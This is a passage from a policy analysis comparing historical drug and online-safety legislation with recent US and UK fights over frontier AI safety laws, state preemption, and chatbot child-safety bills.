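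Kefauver's 1961 bill combined measures on drug prices with measures on drug quality. It would have cut the exclusive rights under a new drug's patent from 17 years to three, after which the owner would have had to license competitors for a fee. It would also have given the FDA more control over how companies tested drugs. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed the bill, and the Kennedy White House did not support it at first. Tobbell describes it as "all but dead" until news of thalidomide reached the United States.

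### How thalidomide became a political event

Thalidomide was a sedative that a German company introduced in 1956, and some women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the FDA, thought the company's evidence resembled testimonials more than clinical research. She refused to clear the drug, even though Merrell complained to her superior and threatened to go to the head of the agency. Late in 1961 a doctor in Germany and another in Australia independently linked the drug to severe birth defects.

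Swann puts the number of births affected by thalidomide worldwide at 8,000 to 10,000. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given the pills to nearly 20,000 patients as an experimental drug. The FDA did not know how widely Merrell was distributing them.

At first this had little effect on American politics. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had seen affected babies in Europe, warned Congress in the spring of 1962, but newspapers ran only a few reports about it. Kefauver and his staff, whose bill was struggling, then leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*. The paper ran it on the front page in July, and coverage spread around the world. In August President Kennedy told Americans that thalidomide might still be in their medicine cabinets. Kefauver's team acted as policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's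 sense. They had a bill ready and turned a disaster abroad into an American problem that the bill could address.

By then the bill was much weaker than Kefauver had intended. The Nation's *Watering the Drug Bill* (1962) called the version about to reach the Senate floor "only a shadow" of what he wanted. According to the headline of *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, a newspaper report on the debate, senators added a power to require tests on animals and rejected a provision that Kefauver hoped would lower prices. The House approved the final text by 347 votes to none on 4 October (Voteview, *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*), and it became law six days later.

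The text of the US Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) and Ellenbogen's recollections show what became of the main proposals.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exclusive patent rights for three years, then compulsory licences | Dropped; the law's only section on patents concerns information about them |
| Generic name in type as large as the brand name | Weakened to at least half the size |
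| Federal licences for drug manufacturers | Dropped; manufacturers only have to register |
| Proof that a new drug is effective | Enacted |
| Certification of antibiotic batches | Extended from a few groups of antibiotics to all those for human use, with exemptions |
| Reports to the FDA on problems with drugs already on sale | Enacted |
| FDA decision within 180 days in place of automatic clearance after 60 | Enacted |
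| Tests on animals before trials in people | Added by the Senate and enacted as a power to require them |
| Patients' consent to taking part in drug trials | Enacted, except where a doctor thought asking was not feasible or not in the patient's interest |

The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" of a drug's effectiveness, which it defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA later interpreted this as requiring randomised trials.

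The price measures lacked the votes before the thalidomide disaster, so it should not be blamed for their loss. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that Kefauver's original bill lacked support in the Senate. A scandal about birth defects gave senators no new reason to support the price measures, but it did help the safety measures. McFadyen's introduction to the Ellenbogen interview says that Congress would probably have passed nothing without thalidomide, and Time's *New Drug Law*, written that October, credited the national shock rather than Kefauver's three years of hearings.

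The new law only loosely matched the disaster, though. Thalidomide seemed to work well as a sedative, so a rule requiring proof of effectiveness would probably not have kept it off the market, and Kelsey had already kept it off using the 1938 safety rule. Thalidomide had exposed the casual distribution of experimental drugs and a clearance system that favoured the company whenever the agency was slow, and Congress dealt with both. It also passed the effectiveness rule, which Swann considers the most important part of the law. Legislators could easily treat that rule as part of the same remedy because it applied to the same products and gave more work to the same agency, whereas shorter patents had no such connection with birth defects.

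The law had large effects on what it covered. The FDA had panels of experts review the drugs it had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and it eventually found about a third of them ineffective. But Tobbell finds that the industry's pricing and profits stayed much the same. This partly fits Leicht's argument that a narrow fix uses up the pressure for a broader one, but reformers kept pressing for tighter control through the 1970s. Tobbell attributes the lack of change to the industry's alliance with academic physicians, who shared its dislike of government control and helped it set up an expert board to advise officials on drug policy.

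### The Online Safety Act and the duties it lost

The UK Online Safety Act began with the 2019 Online Harms White Paper, a plan broad enough to cover many kinds of harm. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible at the time, told a House of Lords inquiry (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026) that the government could have written a list of dos and don'ts for online platforms. He feared that any list would be out of date almost as soon as officials had finished it. The government instead chose a duty of care, which requires companies to look for the risks their services create and reduce them. Frontier safety frameworks rest on similar reasoning, since developers have to identify risks that the legislature could not have listed.

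A draft bill followed in May 2021. It covered illegal material, material harmful to children, and material that was legal but harmful to adults. The duties on this last category were controversial from the start, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *UK Government Scraps Controversial Proposals to Tackle Legal but Harmful Content Online* recounts. *The UK’s Online Safety Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, called them the most controversial and least well understood part of the bill. The version before Parliament in 2022 required the largest platforms to assess such material and state in their terms of service how they would treat it, but did not require them to delete it. Critics replied that companies worried about the regulator would delete lawful posts anyway.

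After a summer in which the whole bill seemed at risk, the government gave way and announced on 28 November 2022 that it would drop the adult duties and strengthen the protection of children (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws*, 2022). Michelle Donelan, then the culture secretary, presented both changes to the Commons the next day as a better balance between safety and free speech (Donelan, *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill*, 2022). LBC's *Government accused of ‘watering down’ Online Safety Bill* (2022) reports that she called the adult duties an "anchor" that had been stalling the bill.

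The government replaced the adult safety duties with what it called a "triple shield" (Kilcoyne, 2022, *The Online Safety Bill*). Platforms would have to remove illegal content, give adults tools to filter what they see, and enforce their terms of service, which they could set themselves.

Donelan removed the adult duties from the bill and kept the children's duties. Her decision closely resembles that of a legislator who wants the popular part of a bill and can reduce opposition by deleting a clause. Ian Russell had campaigned for the bill since his 14-year-old daughter Molly died after seeing material about self-harm online. He told LBC that he could not see the removal of a whole clause as anything but watering down. But campaigners like him had little leverage over the government, because defeating the bill would also have meant losing the children's duties.

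The episode does not exactly match Leicht's forecast. He expects frontier clauses to disappear because few voters have heard of them, whereas the adult duties were the most contested part of the bill. Linking them to child safety probably didn't harm them, because a separate bill on adults would have met the same free-speech objection without the child-safety argument to help it. The link kept the adult duties in the bill for about 18 months, but the government still dropped them when it had to choose.

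### Enforcement and the extension to chatbots

The Act became law on 26 October 2023. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), sets out the slow timetable since then. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on checking users' ages at the end of July 2025, and the government expects full implementation by mid-2027. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. It has fined platforms over illegal content and pornography, and it can ask a court to block a service that does not comply.

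So far the results for children look modest. The chair of the Lords committee told witnesses in November 2026 that, according to Ofcom, children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly in the first nine months of the new duties. Wright replied that this was not necessarily failure, because harms were multiplying, but he also thought Ofcom was using less power than the Act gave it. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped devise the duty of care, noticed that Ofcom's codes concentrated on the two things the Act spelled out, takedown systems and age checks. She had expected the regulator to go further without explicit instructions. If regulators of frontier AI behave the same way, a broad duty to manage catastrophic risk may achieve less than a narrower clause that specifies a test or a deadline.

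The law has kept growing since 2023, mostly to protect children and remove illegal material. In September 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised legislation to make technology companies build protections for children into phones and tablets. Apple and Google had offered changes to make it harder for children to share nude images, but she told MPs that these did not match the scale of the crisis (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). In November the online safety minister, Murray, laid stronger codes before Parliament (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). The codes recommend that services use technology to find previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse, and that they ban users who share such material.

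The Act only partly covers AI chatbots. When its duties took effect in 2025, they applied to chatbots that search the live internet or let users share what they produce, but not to standalone chatbots that do neither. The gap became obvious in 2026, when Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Eight in 10 UK children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults (Ofcom, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026).

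The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to close the gap. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) describes the government's consultation on how to use that power. The consultation opened on 8 December 2026 and runs until 26 January 2027, with regulations due later in 2027. Providers would have to assess how likely their chatbot is to generate illegal material and reduce that likelihood. Ofcom could fine a company that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. The proposals also cover image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf.

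This does extend to AI a law that originally dealt with social media and search engines, but it adds none of the core safety provisions for catastrophic risk. The closest overlap is with terrorism and weapons offences, which services already have to guard against. A chatbot provider might therefore have to consider whether its product gives illegal help to a would-be attacker. But the duty concerns the content a service produces for its users. It would not apply to a dangerous model that a developer was still testing internally, or give anyone authority to delay that model's release.

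Supporters of linkage predict that legislators will build on a narrow law once they have passed it. British legislators have done so quickly, but they have not restored the adult duties, and each addition has addressed the same concerns that got the Act through Parliament.

### How far the two histories apply to AI

In the end, legislators in both countries kept the provisions that addressed the concern with the most public support. In Britain that concern was always children's safety. In America it changed while the bill was pending, and Congress was willing to give up Kefauver's original cause. A disaster involving frontier AI could similarly shift the main concern of a bill that began with jobs or chatbots. The British experience suggests that, without such a disaster, a sponsor will protect the clauses on children and be willing to bargain away frontier duties.

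The two cases offer mixed evidence on shared remedies. The effectiveness rule of 1962 succeeded partly because it used the same agency and drug applications as the safety rules. That is encouraging for a single AI audit covering both harm to children and help with weapons. But the British adult duties also shared a regulator and a risk assessment system with the children's duties, and were still dropped. They drew a separate objection, about free speech, that a shared system could not resolve. That objection applies less to a frontier audit, which examines how a developer tests and secures a model, not which lawful opinions people may read. Companies would still object to the audit's cost and to letting outsiders see their secrets.

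Both laws also had the advantage of an existing regulator. The FDA had cleared new drugs for safety since 1938, and its parent department had already drafted reforms when Congress was ready to act. Ofcom existed long before the Online Safety Act. An AI law that requires approval before release would often have to create a new office or give an existing one very unfamiliar work, so the comparison with 1962 makes frontier rules look easier to introduce than they are likely to be.

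The 1938 law is a harder test because it introduced the requirement that drugs be cleared before sale. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973) explains that a senator proposed stronger drug controls in 1933, but Congress took no action. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and 107 people died. Congress passed a revised bill the next year, after five years of hearings and four major rewrites. Legislators can therefore create a new kind of power after a disaster, but even here Congress gave it to officials who had enforced a food and drug law since 1906.

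Harm from AI is also harder to see than harm from thalidomide. Doctors traced an unusual and very visible injury to one pill. It might be much harder to prove that a model had contributed to a cyberattack or an outbreak of disease, and a company could dispute its share of the blame for years. Thalidomide does offer advocates of frontier AI safety measures some hope, because the United States acted even though it had largely avoided the harm. But Taussig's warning had little effect until Kefauver's staff gave reporters a hero and a bill that was ready to pass. The well-known drug laws are also a biased sample, because histories of reform rarely cover disasters that produced no legislation.

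Differences between the political systems matter most for the British case. A British government normally controls the text of its bill and a majority in the Commons, so Donelan could announce the removal of the adult duties before MPs had voted on it. In Congress, a sponsor has to satisfy committees, two chambers and the president. Each can demand that a clause be removed, though a determined member can sometimes insist on keeping it. American states where one party holds the governorship and both chambers, as Democrats did in California and New York in 2025, are closer to Britain. In those states, the governor's objections can matter more than the size of a bill's majority.

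## The 2025 coalition against a federal ban on state AI laws

State legislators can pass frontier AI safety rules, whether or not they link them to other political concerns, only while Congress allows state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on those laws into President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with the support of the White House and the party's leaders in both chambers. The moratorium failed because child-safety campaigners, unions, musicians, governors and AI safety groups all opposed it, mostly for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

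### A ban attached to a budget

The House text, which TCAI's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces, would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws that restricted AI. Because it dealt with enforcement, it would have suspended existing laws as well as new ones. Its drafters placed it in a section on modernising government computer systems. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known it contained the ban, as Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

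The ban's supporters also used linkage, attaching the controversial measure to a bill that nearly every Republican in Congress wanted to pass.

In the Senate, Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The Byrd Rule excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget from reconciliation bills, so a plain ban on state laws was unlikely to qualify. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Under the version his committee released on 5 June, states could share in $500 million for AI infrastructure only if they paused their AI regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025). Cruz later described the moratorium in the text as a "temporary pause", Axios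 (2025) reported, and the Senate's parliamentarian let it through.

Cruz presented the pause as voluntary, since a state could turn the money down. But he had put the $500 million into BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal programme to extend broadband, and the new text also changed the rules for BEAD grants that states had already won. According to Bullock and Arnold's *The AI Moratorium* (2025), if a state took any of the new money and then broke the pause, even unintentionally, the Commerce Department could withdraw its earlier grant as well. A state that refused the new money would be safer, but if it lost its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, it could get the funds back only by accepting the pause. They also thought private companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its laws.

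Tying the ban to broadband funding got it past the Byrd Rule but made it harder to pass. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes how opponents quickly warned states that the full $42 billion was at risk. The risk of losing that money gave governors with no strong views on AI a reason to object, which fits Sebenius's observation that adding an issue can destroy a deal.

### Why so many groups could agree

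Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed an AI law to protect children. The ban would have undone it, and Texas legislators would not meet again in regular session for two years. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to the leaders of Congress to defend their states' powers. Tennessee's musicians wanted to keep the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, with over 40,000 members, feared losing state laws against automation, and the Teamsters called the ban a disaster for working people. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that Congress would override state laws without replacing them with federal safeguards.

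AI safety groups did much of the organising. Encode wrote to Congress with Fairplay, Common Sense Media and Young People's Alliance, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee posted the letter on her official website. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a bipartisan group that lobbies for AI safeguards, says it helped assemble over 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators, and gathered more than 25,000 petitions from voters. The campaign group Demand Progress organised a separate list of over 140 organisations.

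These groups could work together because they all wanted one clause deleted. Leicht describes this kind of unity against a shared threat as easy. Campaigners said very little about frontier AI. The letter from the 130 groups discussed children, artists and consumers but not catastrophic risk. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports Greene's warning that nobody could tell how powerful AI would become over the coming decade, which came closer to addressing frontier AI than most of the safety groups' public letters did.

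### The Cruz-Blackburn compromise

If every Senate Democrat voted to delete the ban, they would need four Republicans to join them. Blackburn, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley had already asked the majority leader to remove it, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, and others had expressed concern. Cruz needed to win back at least one of them, and he could try to meet Blackburn's specific demands, which were protections for recording artists and for laws against child sexual abuse material.

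On 29 June the two senators announced a deal that cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on children's online safety, sexual abuse material and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But according to the text reproduced in Reason, these laws were exempt only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

Arnold and Bullock (2025) published another commentary, *The AI Moratorium*, that same evening. They pointed out that the ELVIS Act, which was written to stop AI from cloning singers' voices, puts nearly all of its burden on AI companies and so would probably fail the test meant to save it. They conceded that the test's wording could perhaps be read another way, but said companies would certainly go to court over it.

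There was no such ambiguity about state frontier laws, because the draft still blocked laws that regulated AI models, as News From The States reported at the time. A law requiring a few developers to publish a safety framework isn't a law on child safety or likeness, and it is hard to describe as a general law that happens to affect AI. Cruz had offered the frontier groups nothing, though he had made concessions to the allies whose senator he needed.

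The child-safety groups rejected the offer anyway. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the new language without consulting it, and the 130 groups warned that states would have to defend their laws against the "burden" test. Both objections appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of hostile statements issued as Democrats filed an amendment to delete the ban. The podcaster Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis also urged conservatives to call their senators and stop an "AI amnesty".

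Blackburn backed out of the compromise on Monday evening. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", in a statement reproduced in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025). She then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in proposing to delete the whole provision. Cruz withdrew the compromise. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Cruz said it would have passed easily if Blackburn had kept supporting it, that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", and that "outside interests" had killed it.

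Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to delete the ban. Cruz voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Trump signed the budget without it three days later.

The lopsided vote exaggerates opposition to the ban. *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB* quotes a reporter who, after Blackburn withdrew, counted three likely Republican votes against the ban, one short of the number needed to delete it. Davis replied that there were more. The same commentary explains that Tillis was voting against all amendments on principle. Once Cruz had lost, his colleagues had nothing to gain by voting to save an unpopular clause, so the tally can't show how many would have accepted a better compromise.

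Leicht expects popular partners to accept a deal that leaves out the frontier clause. They refused such a deal in June 2025, but they did so because they thought it would fail to protect their own laws. In her statement, Blackburn also set conditions for preemption: a federal child-safety law and a privacy framework, neither of which would have to contain a frontier rule. By June 2026 the White House was offering Congress a similar trade. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) lists children's online safety, digital likeness and age checks as what the White House offered in return for preemption.

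### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption, led by House majority leader Steve Scalise and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, next tried to add it to the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that they wanted to head off new regulation in New York and California, the two states with the best-known frontier bills. Over 250 organisations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Children's Advocacy Institute, opposed the plan in a letter published by Demand Progress as *250+ Orgs to Congress*. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

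Krutz found that measures attached to a big bill nearly always become law with it. Preemption, however, failed twice in six months, both times before the larger bill's final vote. Its opponents had noticed the attempt to attach it in time and made including it politically difficult for the leaders who controlled the text. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that the coalition held because Scalise and Cruz kept proposing to block state laws without offering a strong federal standard, and predicts that they will concede more next time.

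On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register. A president cannot repeal a state's law by order, so *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days and deny the states that had them some of their remaining BEAD broadband money. The order also asked two of Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with his policy.

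Trump told his advisers that that draft should not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchases and use of AI. He left room for other exceptions but named none for catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | How it would work | State child-safety laws on AI | State frontier laws |
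|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcement | Blocked | Blocked |
| Senate version, June 2025 | Ten-year pause as a condition of federal money | Blocked in states bound by the condition | Blocked in the same states |
| Cruz-Blackburn deal, 29 June 2025 | Five-year pause on the same condition | Listed as exempt, subject to the "burden" test | Blocked in the same states |
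| Draft law under the December order | Preemption by Congress | Exempt | No named exception |

Over seven months, the sponsors of preemption made child-safety groups successively better offers but made no comparable offer to frontier-safety groups. The carve-out works even if it only keeps child-safety groups neutral, because frontier-safety groups would then have to stop the bill without their most popular ally.

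Other parts of the order targeted frontier rules more directly. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally forced developers to disclose or report information. He also wanted the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. Safety frameworks and incident reports are both forms of disclosure. They are also among the less demanding of the five core provisions, so the order threatened the frontier duties that states were most likely to pass.

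The carve-out only partly protected child-safety laws. It restricted what Trump's advisers could propose to Congress, but his lawyers could still sue over a child-safety law, and his officials could still cut a state's funding because of one. Within months the White House had moved against AI child-safety bills in Utah and Florida, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*, though the Utah bill also included frontier AI duties. Because the carve-out covered laws "relating to" child safety, state sponsors could hope that it might also protect frontier AI clauses in a joint bill, but Congress or a court could just as easily separate them from the child-safety clauses.

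### What the safety groups contributed

The 99–1 vote preserved the states' freedom to enact the five core safety provisions, though it enacted none of them itself. California used that freedom less than three months later, when it passed SB 53 into law. A pause tied to broadband money might not have prevented that, since California could have refused the new funds. But legislators would have had to weigh every duty on frontier developers against the risk to a large federal grant, and a governor who wanted to veto a bill could have cited that risk.

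Frontier groups gained a lot from a campaign in which they seldom had to argue their own case. It is less clear whether they changed the result. ARI says its organising played a large role. Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists told The Verge that the credit belonged entirely to Bannon and Davis, who claimed that 3,000 people had contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, told AP that Republican hostility to Big Tech had been "the differentiating factor".

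All of these witnesses have a stake in how the story is told. ARI needs to show its supporters results, and a lobbyist who has just lost may rather blame a podcast than the text he was defending. The staffers were also describing the final day. By then, state officials and child-safety groups had been objecting for weeks, and Blackburn already knew that many of the people she wanted to protect did not trust the deal.

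The safety groups' most distinctive contribution may have been their close reading of the legislative text. ARI's Doug Calidas was among those who warned early that the pause put all the BEAD money at risk. After the compromise appeared, ARI told senators that even the ELVIS Act might not survive it, and Blackburn cited "problems with the language" when she explained her change of mind. Given the timing, ARI's analysis may have influenced her, but Bannon and others were pressing her office during the same hours, and nothing on record shows how much each mattered.

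The frontier safety groups probably made the coalition larger and quicker to respond, but the decisive votes came from Republicans who cared about children, artists, states' rights or the power of technology companies. A campaign based on extinction risk alone would almost certainly have lost. Child-safety groups, governors and unions, however, might well have won without the frontier groups' help, and if so they had no obligation to support those groups on the next bill.

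### The Alliance for a Better Future

In March 2026 part of the coalition's conservative wing set up a permanent organisation, the Alliance for a Better Future. It announced in *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) that it would spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying, advertising and public education in Washington and the states. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, had been Virginia's health secretary under a Republican governor, and its chairman, Tim Estes, runs an AI company. Nine organisations sit on its policy council, including the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The launch announcement also listed the Heritage Foundation, but a correction to Mitchell's article states that Heritage is not part of the Alliance.

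The Alliance grew out of earlier campaigns on children's online safety, and its priorities reflect that. Kelly told Fox News that policymakers should focus on children, workers and creators. The launch video shows parents testifying about children harmed by chatbots. In the Alliance's own poll, 77% of likely voters preferred a candidate who wanted safeguards over one who rejected restrictions because China might get ahead, and 88% wanted to ban chatbots from discussing methods of suicide with users. The published questions did not cover audits of frontier models or a government's power to delay a release. One question was about making companies liable when dangerous information from an AI leads to harm, and such liability could in principle apply to a model that helped someone build a weapon.

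Some conservatives who share these priorities see them as a first step. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* argues that warnings of existential risk are unlikely to produce serious policy, partly because the public struggles to respond to dangers it has never experienced. The essay recommends starting with harms to children that people can already see, and suggests that legislators would gain experience they could later use on larger dangers. This is close to the process that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for, though the essay does not commit to when legislators would address the larger dangers.

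Other groups have since given frontier issues more prominence. In September 2026, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). A month later, *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) described a platform that included preventing catastrophic risk alongside protection from digital fakes, safer product design and the states' freedom to pass their own laws.

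## California in 2025: separate bills on child safety and frontier models

In September 2025 California's legislature passed one bill on frontier models and two on chatbots and child safety, and Governor Gavin Newsom had about a month to sign or veto them. The same politicians therefore dealt with frontier safety and a popular concern separately in the same session. The comparison is imperfect because the children's bills never contained a frontier clause. But one of them originally required a safety audit, the kind of provision that supporters of linkage hope to pass by attaching it to a popular cause.

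### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote California's two main frontier bills. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024 with all five core safety provisions. Developers of the largest models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop them. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

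Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. But he did not dismiss catastrophic risk. Governor Newsom's office (2024) announced the same day that he had signed a smaller bill directing the state's Office of Emergency Services to do more work on threats from generative AI, including mass-casualty threats. He also asked three prominent academics and policy experts for a report.

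*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), published in June 2025, took no position on any bill. Under the motto "trust but verify", it recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and that a reporting system collect evidence of harm after release. It did not cover AI's effects on jobs or the environment. The report gave frontier rules political support that did not depend on a popular cause, because Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed his own experts' advice.

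Wiener's second bill, SB 53, began as a narrower bill that combined whistleblower protection with plans for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster (AGORA, *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)*, 2025). The Senate approved it 37–0 before Wiener expanded it in July, according to Bennett's *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, along with yearly independent audits from 2030, but removed the audits in September. The final bill passed the Senate 29–8 and the Assembly 45–7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Wiener probably lost some votes because of the new duties, but not enough to endanger the bill. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

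| Core provision | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Kept |
| Safety framework | Developer must write, publish and follow one | Kept |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Weakened to 15 days in most cases |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Power to order corrections or block a release | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, which a court could enforce | Dropped |

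SB 53 also requires some disclosure. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers must publish a report before making each new frontier model available to others and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the Office of Emergency Services. Even so, the California Legislature's analysis called the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and its approach "very light-touch".

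CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, was the closest SB 53 came to linkage. It gave supporters of wider access to computing a reason to back the bill. The bill's three sponsors were the youth group Encode, the Secure AI Project, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy (California Legislature, 2025). But the law only sets up a consortium to design the cluster, and SB 1047 was vetoed even though it also included CalCompute. SB 53's smaller set of duties and the experts' report better explain why it was signed.

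New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Bommasani and colleagues listed New York among the states considering annual third-party audits for frontier developers, but the state did not enact an audit requirement. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 still banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to an amendment that replaced much of its text with California's. The amendment removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, though New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California's weaker law gave Hochul a text that companies had already accepted, and made it harder for New York's legislators to defend anything stronger.

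### How AB 1064 lost its audit

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, and Common Sense Media sponsored it. The original version included the safety audit that Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media preferred to the final text.

The Senate removed the audit from the bill. Its amendments cut provisions and products that had "raised opposition concerns", according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), and limited the bill to companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. The final text instead barred companies from offering such chatbots to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, as Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* explains.

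The technology trade association CCIA (2025) and its allies welcomed these amendments in a letter to Newsom but still asked him to veto the bill, because they considered its definitions vague and its standards for what a company should know unreasonable. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), other critics said the bill would have required chatbots to give accurate answers and so left companies and regulators to decide what was true.

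Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October. In his veto message, quoted in a later California Legislature analysis, he called the behaviour the bill targeted "abhorrent" but warned that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using the chatbots it covered. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. The lobbying was real, but the bill's text also supports Newsom's objection. A company can rarely prove that a chatbot can't say anything harmful, so a cautious one might have barred minors.

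An audit requirement would have been less open to that objection, because an audited company can still offer its product to teenagers. By replacing the audit with a narrower but stricter rule, the bill's supporters may have made it easier to veto. Newsom might also have vetoed the original version because of its cost or because it covered so many products.

On the same day, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a narrower bill by Senator Steve Padilla. It was part of a package that the governor's office described in *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025). Under SB 243, companies must tell users that a companion chatbot is AI if they might otherwise take it for a person, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and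 it must take reasonable steps to block sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). The law doesn't require companies to commission an independent audit.

The frontier bill became law with three of the five core provisions and without being tied to child safety. Child safety was the more popular cause, but even its own audit requirement did not become law. This is weak evidence against the prediction that frontier rules do worse alone, because Wiener had a year to revise a vetoed bill and a report from the governor's chosen experts to guide him, while Bauer-Kahan had neither. Nobody tried a joint bill in California that year, so the outcome doesn't show whether parents' groups would have helped Wiener keep his audit. It does show that a popular subject gives little protection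 to a clause that industry dislikes when the legislature has a milder bill on the same subject ready for signature.

### The ballot measure and Adam's Law

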